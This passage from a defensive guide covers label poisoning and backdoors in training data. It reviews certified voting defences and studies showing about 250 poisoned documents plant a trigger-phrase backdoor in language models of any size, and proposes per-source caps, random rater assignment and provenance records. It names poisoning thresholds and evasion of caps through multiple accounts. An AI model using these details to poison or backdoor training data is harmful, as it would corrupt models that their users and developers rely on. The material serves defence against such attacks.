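Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 changed labels. When the attacker could also add or remove images, the guarantee covered only nine such changes. With 300 false labels, FLIP succeeded against an ordinary network 55% or 95% of the time, depending on which of the two stronger triggers it used. The guarantee therefore covers enough false labels to matter, but not the 1,000 with which FLIP almost always succeeded.

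The guarantee covers only a few changes when the defence uses few models. Yang and colleagues tried this defence with five models, for which the formula covers at most two changes. The attacker had added 100 files per target, so it's not surprising that the attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

Using many models leaves each one with very little data. With 1,000 models, each would learn from only 50 of the CIFAR-10 labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) question whether so many models are necessary. The vote-counting formula assumes that one false label is always enough to change a model's vote, whereas they calculate how many false labels are actually needed.

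Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, with ties going to the original winner. The simple formula guarantees the result against up to three changed labels. If changing any model's vote takes at least 40 false labels, the attacker needs at least 160 to change four votes, so the guarantee covers 159. In one CIFAR-10 test, Mohgaonkar and colleagues reached a median guarantee of 219 labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000. Their calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

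The supplier could also adapt the voting method to count raters instead of labels. If it put all of a rater's letters in the same part, a dishonest rater could change at most one vote, however many labels they falsified. By the same reasoning as the original proof, the 36–14 vote would then be safe against 11 dishonest raters. The supplier would need to know which accounts belong to the same person, though. Voting would also be harder to apply to the insurer's chatbot, because 50 chatbots would rarely write the same answer.

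### Capping each source by number

A cap limits how many labels the trainer accepts from one source. A fixed number is probably safer than a percentage of the dataset, because experiments with language models suggest that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, planting a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a small model and 0.00016%, a share more than 20 times smaller, for the largest. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing models, and in the experiments with user votes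 described earlier.

Suppose a trainer accepts up to 0.1% of its labels from any one source. That allows five labels per source in a dataset of 5,000, but 1,000 in a dataset of a million, which is four times the number that was enough in these experiments. The cap should therefore be a fixed number of labels rather than a percentage.

A cap just below 250 wouldn't necessarily be safe, though. The attackers in Souly and colleagues' tests wrote whole documents, which gave them more power than changing labels would, but other attacks have needed fewer examples. The malware detectors, for instance, were often fooled by five files per target. A trainer could plant increasing numbers of false labels in a copy of its data, retrain each time, and set the cap well below the number at which the attack begins to work.

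Small trainers may not be able to afford a strict cap. If the supplier's 5,000 letters are split among 40 raters, each labels 125, and a cap of 50 letters per rater would require at least 100 raters. Random assignment is a cheaper precaution. Suppose 20 of the letters name the repair firm and five false labels are enough to plant the backdoor. A rater who can choose which letters to label could pick all 20, but one who gets 125 letters at random has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving five or more of them.

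Attackers can get around a cap by using several accounts. With a cap of 50 labels per account, five accounts can submit 250. The trainer should count accounts together if they share payment details or submit nearly identical work, and should set a separate limit for each broker or outside service. If a service supplies most of the labels, as antivirus engines do, the trainer can instead cap the number of files from each submitter.

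### What to record for each label

A cap requires the trainer to know where each label came from, and so does a later trace. The minimum record is short:

| What to record | How a later trace uses it |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the example as the source saw it | To match a flagged example with its label, even if someone has edited the text since |
| The original label and every later change, with the date and the person responsible | To find false labels that staff have already corrected |
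| The rater, account or service that set the label, and any broker in between | To add up influence scores by source and ask the right company about it |
| Whoever submitted the example, if that was someone else | To tell a dishonest labelling service from one that an outsider deceived |
| The version and raw output of any software that set the label | To repeat the labelling and see where several tools disagreed |
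| The time, the batch and the version of the instructions | To tell a coordinated attack from a misunderstood instruction |
| The group of near-copies that the example belongs to | To check whether many small variations came from one source |
| The training runs that used the label, and its weight in each | To rule out labels that could not have affected the model in the complaint |

Preference labels also need the details listed earlier, such as the prompt and both responses. Any hashes the trainer commits to before training should cover the whole record.

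The record can use a code instead of the rater's name, which reduces the privacy risk. The broker would then hold the list matching codes to people, and the trainer's contract should require the broker to keep it for as long as anyone uses the model.
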